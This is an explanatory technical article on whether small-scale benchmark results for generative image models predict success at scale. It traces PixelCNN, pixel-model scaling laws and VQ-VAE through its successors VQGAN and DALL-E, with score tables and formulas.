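# Do small-scale results for generative models predict success at scale? The record of PixelCNN, VQ-VAE, diffusion and other methods

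## What a small-scale result is, and what it might predict

A generative image model is a program that learns from a collection of images and then produces new, similar ones. Researchers usually try a new kind of model first on a toy dataset, which is small and simple enough for quick experiments. The systems that turn written descriptions into detailed pictures are far larger and learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images. A training run of that size costs too much to spend on every new idea, so anyone who reads about a promising method has to guess from its small-scale results how it would do in a large system.

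"Scale" can refer to the compute used for training, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of data, or the resolution of the images. Researchers count compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. These quantities tend to grow together, but an experiment can be large in one and small in another. What counts as small also changes with time. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) described ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, as a large-scale dataset. Ten years later, *DiffusionBench* (Leng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats ImageNet as a convenient test whose results may not carry over to larger experiments.

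### The ladder of tests

The most basic test is MNIST, a set of digits handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The digits are greyscale, centred and all the same size. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend it to people who want to try out a method without spending much effort on preparing data. Van den Oord and colleagues ran their model on MNIST as a "sanity check", and MNIST results should be treated as roughly that.

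CIFAR-10 is a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky gives its exact composition in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an archive of datasets, its makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate deep generative models, though many people know it as a test for classifiers (networks that label images).

ImageNet provides three further steps up in scale. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that nearly everyone uses, which was built for a yearly object-recognition contest and has 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds. Van den Oord and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32×32 and 64×64 pixels for generative modelling, and Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) released similar sets with category labels in *A Downsampled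 Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*. At 256×256, the usual task is class-conditional generation, in which the model is given a category and has to produce a picture of it. Leng and colleagues report that research on the currently dominant kind of model has converged on this task, at 256×256 and 512×512.

Text-to-image generation, where the model receives a free-form description, is at the top. The training data are captioned pictures from the web. *LAION-5B* (2022) made 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English, available to researchers outside large companies. Current training sets vary widely in size. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) used about 326 million web pairs and 48 million synthetic images. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) started from more than 10 billion raw images and kept nearly 5 billion, for a model with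 over 80 billion parameters. MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) used about 3 billion images for a model with 5 billion parameters.

| Test | Training images | Image size in pixels | Colour values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 28×28, greyscale | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 32×32 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet 32×32 | 1,281,167 | 32×32 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 1,281,167 | 64×64 | 12,288 |
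| ImageNet 256×256 | 1,281,167 | 256×256 | 196,608 |
| Web-scale text-to-image | about 370 million to 5 billion | often 1024×1024 or more | 3.1 million at 1024×1024 |

The largest of these training sets has about a hundred thousand times as many images as CIFAR-10, and each image is about a thousand times larger. Most of the growth in data comes between ImageNet and the sets collected from the web. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran et al., 2026) provides a shared benchmark between those sizes, with 100 million captioned training images and a million test images.

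The task also changes with scale. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that accepts prompts of up to about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) and lays out slides and posters full of text. MOSI.AI tested image generators on passages that averaged 1,340 characters, and found that the models with downloadable weights reproduced between 11.8% and 96.3% of the text. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, fewer than one for each of those characters, so nobody could measure this ability at such small scales, whatever the method.

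### The families of models

An autoregressive model generates data one element at a time, each conditioned on those before it. In van den Oord and colleagues' PixelCNN, the elements are the colour values of the pixels, taken row by row from the top left. The probability of a whole image is the product of the individual predictions, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … Training can process all positions at once, but generation has to go through them in order.

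A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses an encoder to compress an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder to rebuild the image from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a simple bell-curve distribution (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). Because of this penalty, a user can draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a new image. Plain VAEs tend to produce blurry images because a decoder that minimises squared error moves towards the average of the plausible outputs.

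VQ-VAE (vector-quantized VAE) replaces each piece of the code with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, so an image becomes a small grid of discrete symbols. A separate model, often autoregressive, then learns to generate these grids. The encoder and decoder together form a tokenizer, and the compressed representation between them is a latent space.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator trained against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. This training does not require the generator to assign a probability to an image.

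A normalizing flow turns random noise into an image through an invertible function. Running the function backwards from a real image makes it possible to compute the exact probability that the model gives that image. But every layer must be invertible and keep this probability practical to compute, which rules out many network designs.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images that have been corrupted by varying amounts. To generate an image, they start with pure noise and remove the noise in steps. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains a network to predict the direction to move along a path from noise to data. Both methods can work on pixels or in a latent space.

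One-step generators, such as consistency models and MeanFlow, aim to turn noise into an image in one or very few passes through the network. If image quality holds up, this saves a lot of computation. Leng and colleagues use 50 passes per image by default for their ordinary diffusion models, and one or two for MeanFlow.

Large systems often mix these families. HunyuanImage 3.0, for example, uses one language model to generate text autoregressively and images by diffusion in the latent space of a VAE.

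### Two scores

Most small-scale results come as one of two numbers. Bits per dimension measures how much probability a model assigns to images that it did not see in training. For an image x with D colour values,

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D,

averaged over the held-out images. Lower is better. Take an image with only four colour values, and suppose an autoregressive model gives the correct values probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, which corresponds to 8 bits, and 8 bits over four values makes 2 bits per dimension.

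The unit can be read as a measure of compression. A colour value has 256 possible levels, so a model that has learned nothing and treats every level as equally likely needs 8 bits per value. Van den Oord and colleagues reported 3.14 bits per value for PixelCNN on CIFAR-10. A compression program using that model could store an average test picture in about 9,600 bits, compared with 24,576 for the raw file.

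The score depends on the images as much as on the model. The best CIFAR-10 figure in the same paper was 3.00, while ImageNet at 32×32 gave 3.86. The researchers' explanation was that ImageNet has more variety and that their shrunken copies were sharper, which makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict. So a comparison between two methods means something only on the same dataset, resized in the same way. (For MNIST, papers commonly give the total for the whole image in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and those figures look entirely different.)

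Autoregressive models and normalizing flows yield exact values. VAEs and diffusion models usually yield only a bound, and GANs yield nothing at all. That last gap is one reason for the other score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which needs only a supply of generated images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They generated 50,000 images and ran them through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. From one of its last layers they took a list of features for each image, and then computed the mean m and covariance C of those lists. With m_w and C_w as the same statistics for real images,

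FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2)).

The first term compares the average features, and the second compares how the features vary together. A score of zero means the two sets match in both respects. Heusel and colleagues checked the measure by damaging face photographs with blur, noise, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily with the damage. Their better GAN reached an FID of 24.8 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and the best model in the comparison by Leng and colleagues reached 1.37 on ImageNet at 256×256.

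Neither score directly measures how good the pictures are. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge pointed out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) that a model can have great likelihood and poor samples, or the reverse (see "What likelihood and FID scores miss").

### What a small result might predict

When a new method does well on CIFAR-10, the most modest prediction is that it can also work at scale, meaning that training will not break down and the pictures will get better with more compute, more data and higher-resolution images. Van den Oord and colleagues made this kind of feasibility prediction at the end of their paper. Because their models had improved as they grew and image data was practically unlimited, they wrote that "more computation and larger models are likely to further improve the results".

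A bolder prediction, that of rank, is that the method that beats its rivals on the small test will also beat them on the large one. Anyone who picks the top entry of a benchmark table for an expensive project is relying on this prediction, which Leng and colleagues set out to test for ImageNet and text-to-image generation. A prediction of rank can be wrong even when a prediction of feasibility is right. If two methods both improve with compute and the weaker one improves faster, it eventually overtakes the other (see "How the better method at small scale can lose at large scale").

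The most demanding prediction is of level, meaning the score a method will reach at a given scale. It requires a formula, which researchers call a scaling law, fitted to the scores of a series of models of increasing size. A single result is not enough, because any number of curves pass through one point. The 2016 paper contains a small series. As the team deepened one of PixelCNN's sister models, its CIFAR-10 score improved from 3.17 bits at three layers to 3.09 at six and 3.06 at twelve. The first doubling of depth gained 0.08 bits and the second only 0.03. A curve fitted to those points would describe the effect of depth on 50,000 tiny photographs, and using it to predict anything else would be risky.

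Some early evidence comes from a related problem, image classification. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested whether conclusions from small experiments carry over to larger ones by training classifiers on ImageNet at 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64. Their smallest run took 0.2 days on one graphics card and their largest took 22 days. At every resolution, the best range of learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) was much the same, and wider networks did better. This suggests that small runs can help someone tune a method they have already chosen. But all the networks were of one type, so the experiment could not show whether two different methods would rank the same way at small and large scale, and none of the networks generated images.

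### What counts as success at scale

"It worked at scale" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the method keeps improving as its developers use more compute. This meaning is the easiest to check, because it only requires training larger versions of the same model, without comparing them to a rival method.

It can also mean that the method matches the best alternative at equal compute. To show this, someone has to train both methods with the same compute and similar care over the settings, and published papers seldom match that closely. In their ImageNet comparison of latent-space models, for example, Leng and colleagues kept one network design of about 615 million parameters, one optimiser and one training length, and changed mainly the encoder that defines the latent space. Even with such controls, "equal compute" can refer to training the model or to running it, and a method may need little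 compute for one and a lot for the other.

Finally, "success at scale" may mean that leading systems use the method. Adoption is what most outsiders care about, but it is often hard to observe. Tencent's team describes the best image generators as mostly closed-source, and the current leaders that MOSI.AI lists, such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, are proprietary. Evidence about adoption therefore comes mostly from systems with published designs and from what companies choose to disclose. Adoption can also be partial. MOSS-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0 both contain a VAE, but it compresses and decompresses images for a diffusion process rather than generating them by itself.

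A method can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. It could improve with every increase in compute yet always perform worse than its rivals. It could also match the best of them and still go unused because people's code, hardware and experience suit other methods. PixelCNN, VQ-VAE, diffusion models, GANs, normalizing flows and one-step generators each need separate judgements on continued improvement, parity at equal compute, and adoption. Those judgements need to be compared with what a reader could have inferred about feasibility, rank and level from each method's first small-scale results.

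## PixelCNN: generating an image one pixel at a time

In 2016 and 2017, PixelCNN and its close relatives had the best published likelihood scores on CIFAR-10. Almost no image generators work pixel by pixel today. But researchers later measured how pixel models improve with compute, so we can separate the question of whether the method scaled from whether it was widely adopted.

### How the network works

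In compact form, PixelCNN's product of predictions is

p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x_<i),

where x_<i stands for all the pixels before xᵢ. This chain rule of probability holds exactly for any distribution over images, so errors come only from the network's estimates of the individual factors. Van den Oord and colleagues split each pixel further into its red, green and blue values:

p(xᵢ | x_<i) = p(R | x_<i) · p(G | x_<i, R) · p(B | x_<i, R, G).

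For each colour value, the network outputs 256 probabilities, one for each possible level.

The network is convolutional, so each layer computes its output at a position from a small window of neighbours and uses the same weights everywhere in the image. An ordinary window would include the current pixel, which the network has to predict, and the pixels to the right and below, which come later in the sequence. A masked convolution excludes them by setting their weights to zero. In PixelCNN's first layer, the window is 7×7 and the mask removes the current colour value and everything after it. Later layers use 3×3 windows and can include the features at the current position, since those features contain only information from earlier values. Each added layer slightly enlarges the network's receptive field, which is the whole region that can influence a prediction.

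During training, the network can predict all the pixels in parallel because the complete image is available. It predicts pixel 500 from the real pixels 1 to 499, not its own predictions of them. During sampling there is no real image, so the program has to draw pixel 1 at random from the predicted probabilities, feed it back into the network, draw pixel 2, and so on.

PixelRNN, introduced in the same paper, uses recurrent layers that carry information across the image row by row or diagonal by diagonal. These layers can use pixels further away than PixelCNN's windows cover, but they must process the rows or diagonals in order, even during training.

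### Scores on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet

The pixel models did very well on likelihood. These are the test scores in bits per dimension, with some rivals from the same period:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 32×32 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model of 2015 | 4.20 or 5.40 | – |
| Real NVP (a normalizing flow) | 3.49 | – |
| PixelCNN | 3.14 | – |
| VAE with IAF | 3.11 | – |
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 3.83 |
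| PixelRNN | 3.00 | 3.86 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | – |

The diffusion model has two scores because the papers report different figures, but both are far behind the other methods' scores. Anyone who had used this table to choose a method for large-scale image generation would have ranked diffusion last.

Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues introduced Gated PixelCNN in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016). They had noticed that stacked masked windows leave a blind spot above and to the right of the current pixel, which can cover a quarter of the potential receptive field. They removed it by running two stacks of layers, one for the rows above and one for the current row. They also added multiplicative gates like those in recurrent networks. Gated PixelCNN roughly matched PixelRNN after 60 hours of training on 32 graphics cards, less than half the time PixelRNN took.

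PixelRNN did slightly better than Gated PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet, which the team explained by saying that "the simpler PixelCNN model scales better". These results are weak evidence of an early crossover, because they come from two different versions of PixelRNN. The one that scored 3.00 on CIFAR-10 used diagonal layers, while the one tested on ImageNet used row layers. The row version had a worse CIFAR-10 score of 3.07, so Gated PixelCNN was already ahead of it on the small dataset.

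*PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) lowered the score to 2.92 with several changes. The original network treated the 256 levels as unrelated categories, so it had to learn that 128 is close to 127. Salimans and colleagues replaced these categories with a mixture of about five bell-shaped curves, rounded to whole levels. They also predicted the three colours of a pixel together, shrank the image inside the network to capture larger structures with less computation, and used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) to reduce overfitting.

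### The same design for sound

The first big test of the PixelCNN architecture outside images was *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016), which generates audio one sample at a time. Each second of audio has at least 16,000 samples, and a stack of ordinary small windows would cover only a small fraction of them. WaveNet therefore spreads out each window's inputs, doubling the spacing with each layer from 1 sample to 512, so that ten layers cover 1,024 samples.

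In the text-to-speech experiment, WaveNet also received linguistic features computed from the text, and listeners rated the results for naturalness on a five-point scale. WaveNet scored 4.21 in US English, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for recorded speech. In Mandarin it scored 4.08, compared with 3.79 for the best older system. So a design developed on small images also worked for speech, where the sequences are much longer, and it beat the established methods.

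The network relied partly on the input text for large-scale structure, though. Its receptive field in those experiments was 240 milliseconds, and the text determined which words came when. Without text, it produced fluent babble of non-existent words. In the music it generated, the genre and instruments changed from second to second, even with a receptive field of several seconds.

Sampling was the weak point, because every second of speech needs 16,000 consecutive predictions. The stated aim of *Parallel WaveNet* (2017) was fast synthesis.

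### The cost of going pixel by pixel

For images, the number of steps grows with the area:

| Image size | Steps, one pixel at a time | Steps, one colour value at a time | Time at 1,000 pixels per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 1 second |
| 128×128 | 16,384 | 49,152 | 16 seconds |
| 1024×1024 | 1,048,576 | 3,145,728 | 17 minutes |

The speed in the last column is only an illustration, and it assumes that each step takes the same amount of work at every image size. In a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the work per step grows with image size because an operation called attention compares each new element with all the earlier ones. If the Transformer stores its earlier computations, the total attention work for an n×n image grows as n⁴, so going from 32×32 to 1024×1024 takes about a million times as much. Without that storage, the total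 grows as n⁶, as *Visual Implicit Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) notes.

In 2020, Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described Image GPT, a Transformer much like the language model GPT-2 but trained on sequences of pixels, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. A standard 224×224 photograph would have made a sequence of about 150,000 colour values, too long for even one layer to fit on a graphics card, so the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32×32 and 64×64. They also reduced the colours to a palette of 512, so that each pixel became one element instead of three.

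Image GPT could complete half-finished pictures plausibly, but its makers were mainly interested in what it had learned about objects. They tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal features. With 32×32 images, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 41.9% with 76 million parameters to 54.5% with 455 million and 60.3% with 1.4 billion. The largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters and 64×64 input, reached 72.0% using combined features from five layers.

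This result was respectable, but it took a great deal of compute. *Image GPT*, OpenAI's companion article, says that training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 graphics card. A comparable model trained with MoCo, a method that learns features without generating images, took about 70 days. OpenAI concluded that the compute required, together with the better accuracy of convolutional networks, ruled out practical use in vision.

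### Power laws for pixel models

The same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, asked whether the improvement with compute follows a formula. They trained Transformers of many sizes on about 100 million web images, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32. At each resolution, the loss (bits per dimension, but in nats) followed a power law plus a constant:

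L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α,

where C is the training compute. The constant L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, which the researchers interpret as the randomness of the images themselves. The other term, the reducible loss, is the part that a better model can remove.

At 32×32, L∞ was 2.21 nats per colour value, or about 3.2 bits, and α was 0.1. This small exponent makes progress steady and slow. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which comes to about 38 times at 8×8, 76 times at 16×16 and 1,000 times at 32×32. Models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect on 8×8 images. To get within one nat per image of the limit at 32×32, the fitted formula calls for more than 10⁴⁶ FLOPs. (Henighan and colleagues point out that no practical task needs a model that good.)

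The loss of a larger model could therefore be predicted. Whether this helps anyone who wants good pictures or useful features is less obvious, and another team checked only some years later.

In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues report work done mostly at Google DeepMind on 300 million images. They trained seven Transformers of different shapes and sizes at each of five compute budgets. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where each token is one pixel, so at a fixed budget a bigger network trains on less data. For each budget, they fitted a curve to the seven results to find the best model size, then fitted power laws across the budgets. The largest budget at 32×32 resolution was 7×10¹⁹ FLOPs. They repeated the procedure at 16×16 and 64×64, for a total of 105 training runs.

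The best ratio for pixels was over 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for text. At 7×10¹⁹ FLOPs, a ratio of 400 means a network of roughly 170 million parameters trained on 68 billion pixels. With the ratio for text, the network would be more than four times as large for the same budget. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how little a single pixel means. A brown pixel could belong to almost anything, so it carries much less information than the word "cat".

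They then tested their formulas on new models trained with 3.5×10²⁰ FLOPs, five times the most compute used in the fit. For ImageNet classification with a linear probe, they predicted 46.39% accuracy and measured 46.41%. For generation, they had the model complete pictures from the top half and computed a Fréchet distance, which is similar to FID but uses features from a different network. They predicted 244 and measured 240. Both predictions were very accurate, though extrapolating to five times the compute is a modest test.

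For someone working from small experiments, the most useful finding is that the best balance of model size and data depended on the goal and the resolution. At 32×32, with compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.56 and the best amount of data as C^0.44 for classification, compared with C^0.49 and C^0.51 for generation. The abstract says that generation needs data to grow three to five times faster, which overstates the difference. By these exponents, ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times the data for generation and 2.8 times for classification. The claim fits the amounts of data better than their growth rates. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the projected optimum for generation is 16.4 billion images, four times the 4.1 billion for classification.

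The exponent for model size rose with resolution. For generation, it was 0.45 at 16×16, 0.48 at 32×32 and 0.57 at 64×64. For classification, it was 0.46, 0.53 and 0.66 at the same resolutions. A developer who used 16×16 images to decide how to divide a budget would therefore build too small a model at 64×64, and the shortfall would grow with the budget. Nobody has measured the exponent at 1024×1024.

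Yan and colleagues also correct Henighan and colleagues' finding that the best model size at 32×32 grows as C^0.65. They find that it grows as C^0.55 for loss. The earlier study took the loss partway through long training runs and treated it as the result of a shorter run, which exaggerates the benefit of larger models. If compute increases 10,000-fold, the best model is 400 times larger under the old exponent and 160 times larger under the new one. The 2020 curves fit the data very well, but the model size they implied for that increase was 2.5 times too large.

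### A forecast for 10²⁴ FLOPs

Yan and colleagues extrapolate their trends to 10²⁴ FLOPs. At 64×64, they project a classification accuracy of 84.9% for a model with 81 billion parameters trained on half a billion images. For generation, they project a Fréchet distance of 92.9 with 20 billion parameters and two billion images. The web has enough pictures, so they see compute as the bottleneck. Since the training compute of leading AI models has been growing by a factor of four to five each year, they expect pixel-by-pixel modelling to become feasible within five years.

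The projected numbers call for caution because they extend almost 3,000 times beyond the largest run, and the researchers warn that the exponents may not hold. Both trends must also slow at some point, but the data don't show where. Projected accuracy rises by 11.1 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would pass 100% before 10²⁶ FLOPs. The projected Fréchet distance falls by about 72 with each tenfold increase, so by 10²⁵ FLOPs it would be well below 49.6, the distance for real photographs shrunk to 64×64.

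A bigger problem is that "feasible" here means only that enough compute would be available. Yan and colleagues note that two established methods for learning image features, MAE and DINO, reach comparable accuracy with 4.6×10²⁰ and 2.1×10²⁰ FLOPs. Pixel prediction would need thousands of times as much. Growth in compute makes that requirement easier to meet, but competing methods can use the extra compute too.

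### Where pixel models spend their capacity

PixelCNN takes so much compute partly because likelihood counts every bit equally, and a photograph contains far more bits about details like the grain of a carpet than about things like the presence of a dog.

Sander Dieleman, one of WaveNet's creators, uses diffusion models to make this argument in *Diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2023). In a diffusion model's training images, heavy noise hides everything except the large shapes, while light noise hides only fine detail, so the weight given to each noise level determines how much training emphasizes each. Training on likelihood is equivalent to using a weighting that puts much more emphasis on the lightest noise, and hence on the finest detail, than the usual uniform weighting does. Dieleman concludes that autoregressive pixel models "end up spending way too much of their capacity on perceptually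 meaningless detail".

When van den Oord and colleagues conditioned Gated PixelCNN on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the samples looked much better but the likelihood barely changed. This is because a label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries only about 10 bits of information, which is 0.003 bits per dimension when spread over the 3,072 colour values of a 32×32 image. By comparison, the gap between Gated PixelCNN and PixelRNN on CIFAR-10 was ten times larger.

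Salimans and colleagues provide even more direct evidence. They limited a version of their model to a patch of earlier pixels at most 15 wide and 8 high, and added layers that did not enlarge this patch. It scored 3.03 on CIFAR-10, matching Gated PixelCNN, but its samples had no global structure. Evidently, a network can get a near-record score from local texture alone ("What likelihood and FID scores miss" covers the general problem).

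Dieleman adds that such models "never get around to modelling larger-scale structure", but the evidence supports this claim less well. Image GPT's features became better for recognising objects as its loss fell. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their pixel models to classify images and found that accuracy kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had almost levelled off. They suggest that much of the meaning may lie in the "last few bits". Pixel models seem to learn larger-scale structure late, after they have learned a great deal of texture.

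### Predictable and too expensive

Pixel models kept improving with more compute, as hoped in the 2016 paper, and their loss fell predictably enough to fit a formula. At equal compute, they did much worse than MoCo, MAE and DINO at learning features. There is no equally clean comparison for generation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their completion test does not allow one with latent-space diffusion models. But they describe next-pixel prediction as far behind the mainstream since Image GPT, and attribute this to the rise of more compute-efficient methods.

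Some researchers still generate images in pixel space, but one patch at a time. *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) describes a model that predicts a compact intermediate state for each patch and turns it into pixels with a one-step denoising decoder. Cutting a 256×256 image into 16×16 patches, for example, reduces the number of steps from 65,536 to 256. The largest version reached an FID of 1.94, and a version with 135 million parameters beat earlier pixel-space autoregressive models with billions.

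A reader in 2016 could have calculated that a 1024×1024 picture would take about a million steps, but could not have known the exponents or that diffusion would rise from the bottom of the table. Van den Oord was among the first to try to reduce that number of steps. In 2017 he and two colleagues kept the autoregressive model but shortened the sequence by compressing the image before generating it (see "VQ-VAE: compressing images before generating them").

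## VQ-VAE: compressing images before generating them

VQ-VAE compressed images into discrete codes, which made larger images manageable for an autoregressive model. Large systems still compress images before generating them, but many no longer use discrete codes.

### From pixels to codes

The design of van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder is a convolutional network that turns an image x into a grid of vectors. The codebook holds K vectors e₁, …, e_K of the same length. At each position of the grid, the program replaces the encoder's output E(x) with the nearest codebook vector, e_k, where

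k = argmin_j ‖E(x) − e_j‖.

Only the index k needs to be stored. The decoder looks up the corresponding vectors and rebuilds the image from them.

In the ImageNet experiment, each image had 128×128 pixels with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, for a total of 49,152 values, or 393,216 bits. The encoder reduced each image to a 32×32 grid of codes. The codebook had 512 entries, so each code took 9 bits and the whole grid took 9,216, about 43 times fewer than the original image. For an autoregressive model, the drop from 49,152 predictions to 1,024 matters even more. The grid has as many positions as a CIFAR-10 image has pixels, so PixelCNN could generate much larger photographs while working at a size it was known to handle.

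Choosing the nearest codebook vector makes the encoder hard to train. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the error would change if each number changed slightly. A slight change in the encoder's output usually leaves the chosen vector the same, so no useful gradient reaches the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. Suppose the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.9) and the nearest codebook vector is (1, 1). If a smaller first number would reduce the decoder's error, training lowers the 0.8, even though the decoder received a 1. After enough of these adjustments, a different vector may become the nearest.

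The loss has three terms. In the squared-error form that Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019), in *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, give, it is

L = ‖x − D(e)‖² + ‖sg[E(x)] − e‖² + β‖sg[e] − E(x)‖²,

where D is the decoder and e the chosen codebook vector. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat whatever is inside it as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error, which trains the encoder and decoder. Since the copied gradient bypasses the codebook, the second term is needed to pull the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third, called the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry and stops it from drifting. The 2017 team set β to 0.25 and found that anything from 0.1 to 2.0 worked about equally well.

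This training produces a compressor but no way of choosing codes for a new image. The team therefore trained a PixelCNN, called the prior, on the code grids of the training images in a separate second stage. To generate an image, the prior produces the 1,024 codes one at a time, and the decoder turns them all into pixels in a single pass.

### Worse than a VAE on CIFAR-10

Van den Oord and colleagues report that VQ-VAE scored slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary VAE with the same network design, at 4.67 bits per dimension compared with 4.51. VIMCO, an earlier way of training discrete codes, scored 5.14. All three figures are bounds. PixelCNN had already reached 3.14 on this dataset, so anyone choosing by likelihood had no reason to pick VQ-VAE.

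The benchmark probably tested only half of the method, leaving out the PixelCNN that would generate the codes. The description of this experiment mentions only simple priors that treat the codes as independent. The researchers were also comparing discrete codes with continuous ones. Discrete codes had always done worse, mostly in tests on small datasets such as MNIST, and the researchers were pleased to have nearly closed the gap.

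"Neural Discrete Representation Learning," the VQ-VAE paper, also went well beyond toy data. Its ImageNet reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals, and it showed samples of foxes, whales and pickup trucks but reported no score for them. The model compressed frames from a 3D game environment and generated short videos entirely in code space. For speech, the paper trained a prior on code sequences 128 times shorter than the waveform. WaveNet had babbled when it had no text to follow, but this model produced clear words and parts of sentences. Guessing the phoneme from each code alone was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes.

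A reader in 2017 could have learned more from these experiments than from the CIFAR-10 score. They suggested that compression kept much of the content while making it easier to learn long-range structure, which PixelCNN and WaveNet had both struggled with.

### What the successors had to add

| System | Image size | Codes per image | Codebook entries | Model that generates the codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
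| VQ-VAE (2017) | 128×128 | 1,024 | 512 | PixelCNN |
| VQ-VAE-2 (2019) | 256×256 | 5,120 | 512 | Two PixelCNNs, one with attention |
| VQGAN (2020) | 256×256 | 256 | 16,384 | Transformer |
| DALL-E (2021) | 256×256 | 1,024 | 8,192 | Transformer, 12 billion parameters |
| Parti (2022) | 256×256 | 1,024 | 8,192 | Transformer, up to 20 billion parameters |

VQ-VAE-2 splits the codes into two grids, a 32×32 one for overall shape and a 64×64 one for local detail. For faces at 1024×1024, Razavi and colleagues added a third. They also discarded samples that a classifier did not recognise as the intended category, which lowered the FID on ImageNet from about 30 to about 10. The compressor now seriously limited image quality, since compressing and restoring real photographs gave an FID of about 10, whereas perfect restoration would have given about 2. VQ-VAE-2 did better on another test. A classifier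 trained only on its samples labelled 54.8% of real test images correctly, compared with 42.7% for one trained on samples from BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN.

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) suggested, as future work, replacing the squared error with a loss closer to human perception, such as a GAN's. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) did this with VQGAN, which compares the features a trained network extracts from the original and the reconstruction, and uses a discriminator to penalise patches that look artificial. This allowed a 256×256 image to be compressed to 256 codes, with a reconstruction FID of 4.98. The complete system, which also replaced PixelCNN with a Transformer, reached an FID of 15.8 without discarding samples, about half that of VQ-VAE-2, with roughly a tenth of the parameters.

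Esser and colleagues also tested compression on CIFAR-10. With the same compute budget, a Transformer trained on 16×16 codes achieved an 18.6% better FID than the same design trained on 32×32 pixels, and generated images 14 times faster. This small-scale result correctly suggested that compression helps, but it could not show how much to compress larger images. On large photographs of faces, shrinking each side by a factor of 8 still produced faults such as half-bearded faces, and only a factor of 16 gave consistent ones. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 image by the same factor would leave only four codes.

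*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's DALL-E, which trains its discrete autoencoder differently. For each position, the encoder scores all 8,192 codes. During training, the decoder receives a random blend of code vectors weighted by those scores, a technique called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Because the blending is smooth, ordinary gradients can pass through it. A "temperature" setting falls gradually until the blend is close to a single code. The Transformer, trained on 250 million image-text pairs, then treats a caption and the image codes as one sequence.

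In a comparison on everyday photographs, people judged DALL-E's picture more realistic than an earlier specialised GAN's 90% of the time. DALL-E had the advantage of generating 512 candidates for each caption, from which a separate network picked the best. But the compressor lost fine detail such as fur and shop signs. DALL-E's FID was within two points of the best earlier system's, and DALL-E led by about six points when Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred both the real and the generated images.

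They had run preliminary experiments with up to 1.2 billion parameters on 3.3 million pairs. They write that the hardest part of the project was getting the model to train past a billion parameters in 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the numbers used in training became too small for the format and were rounded to zero, so the researchers had to rescale these numbers separately for each block of the network. The small runs could support the basic approach without showing how much engineering the full-sized model would need.

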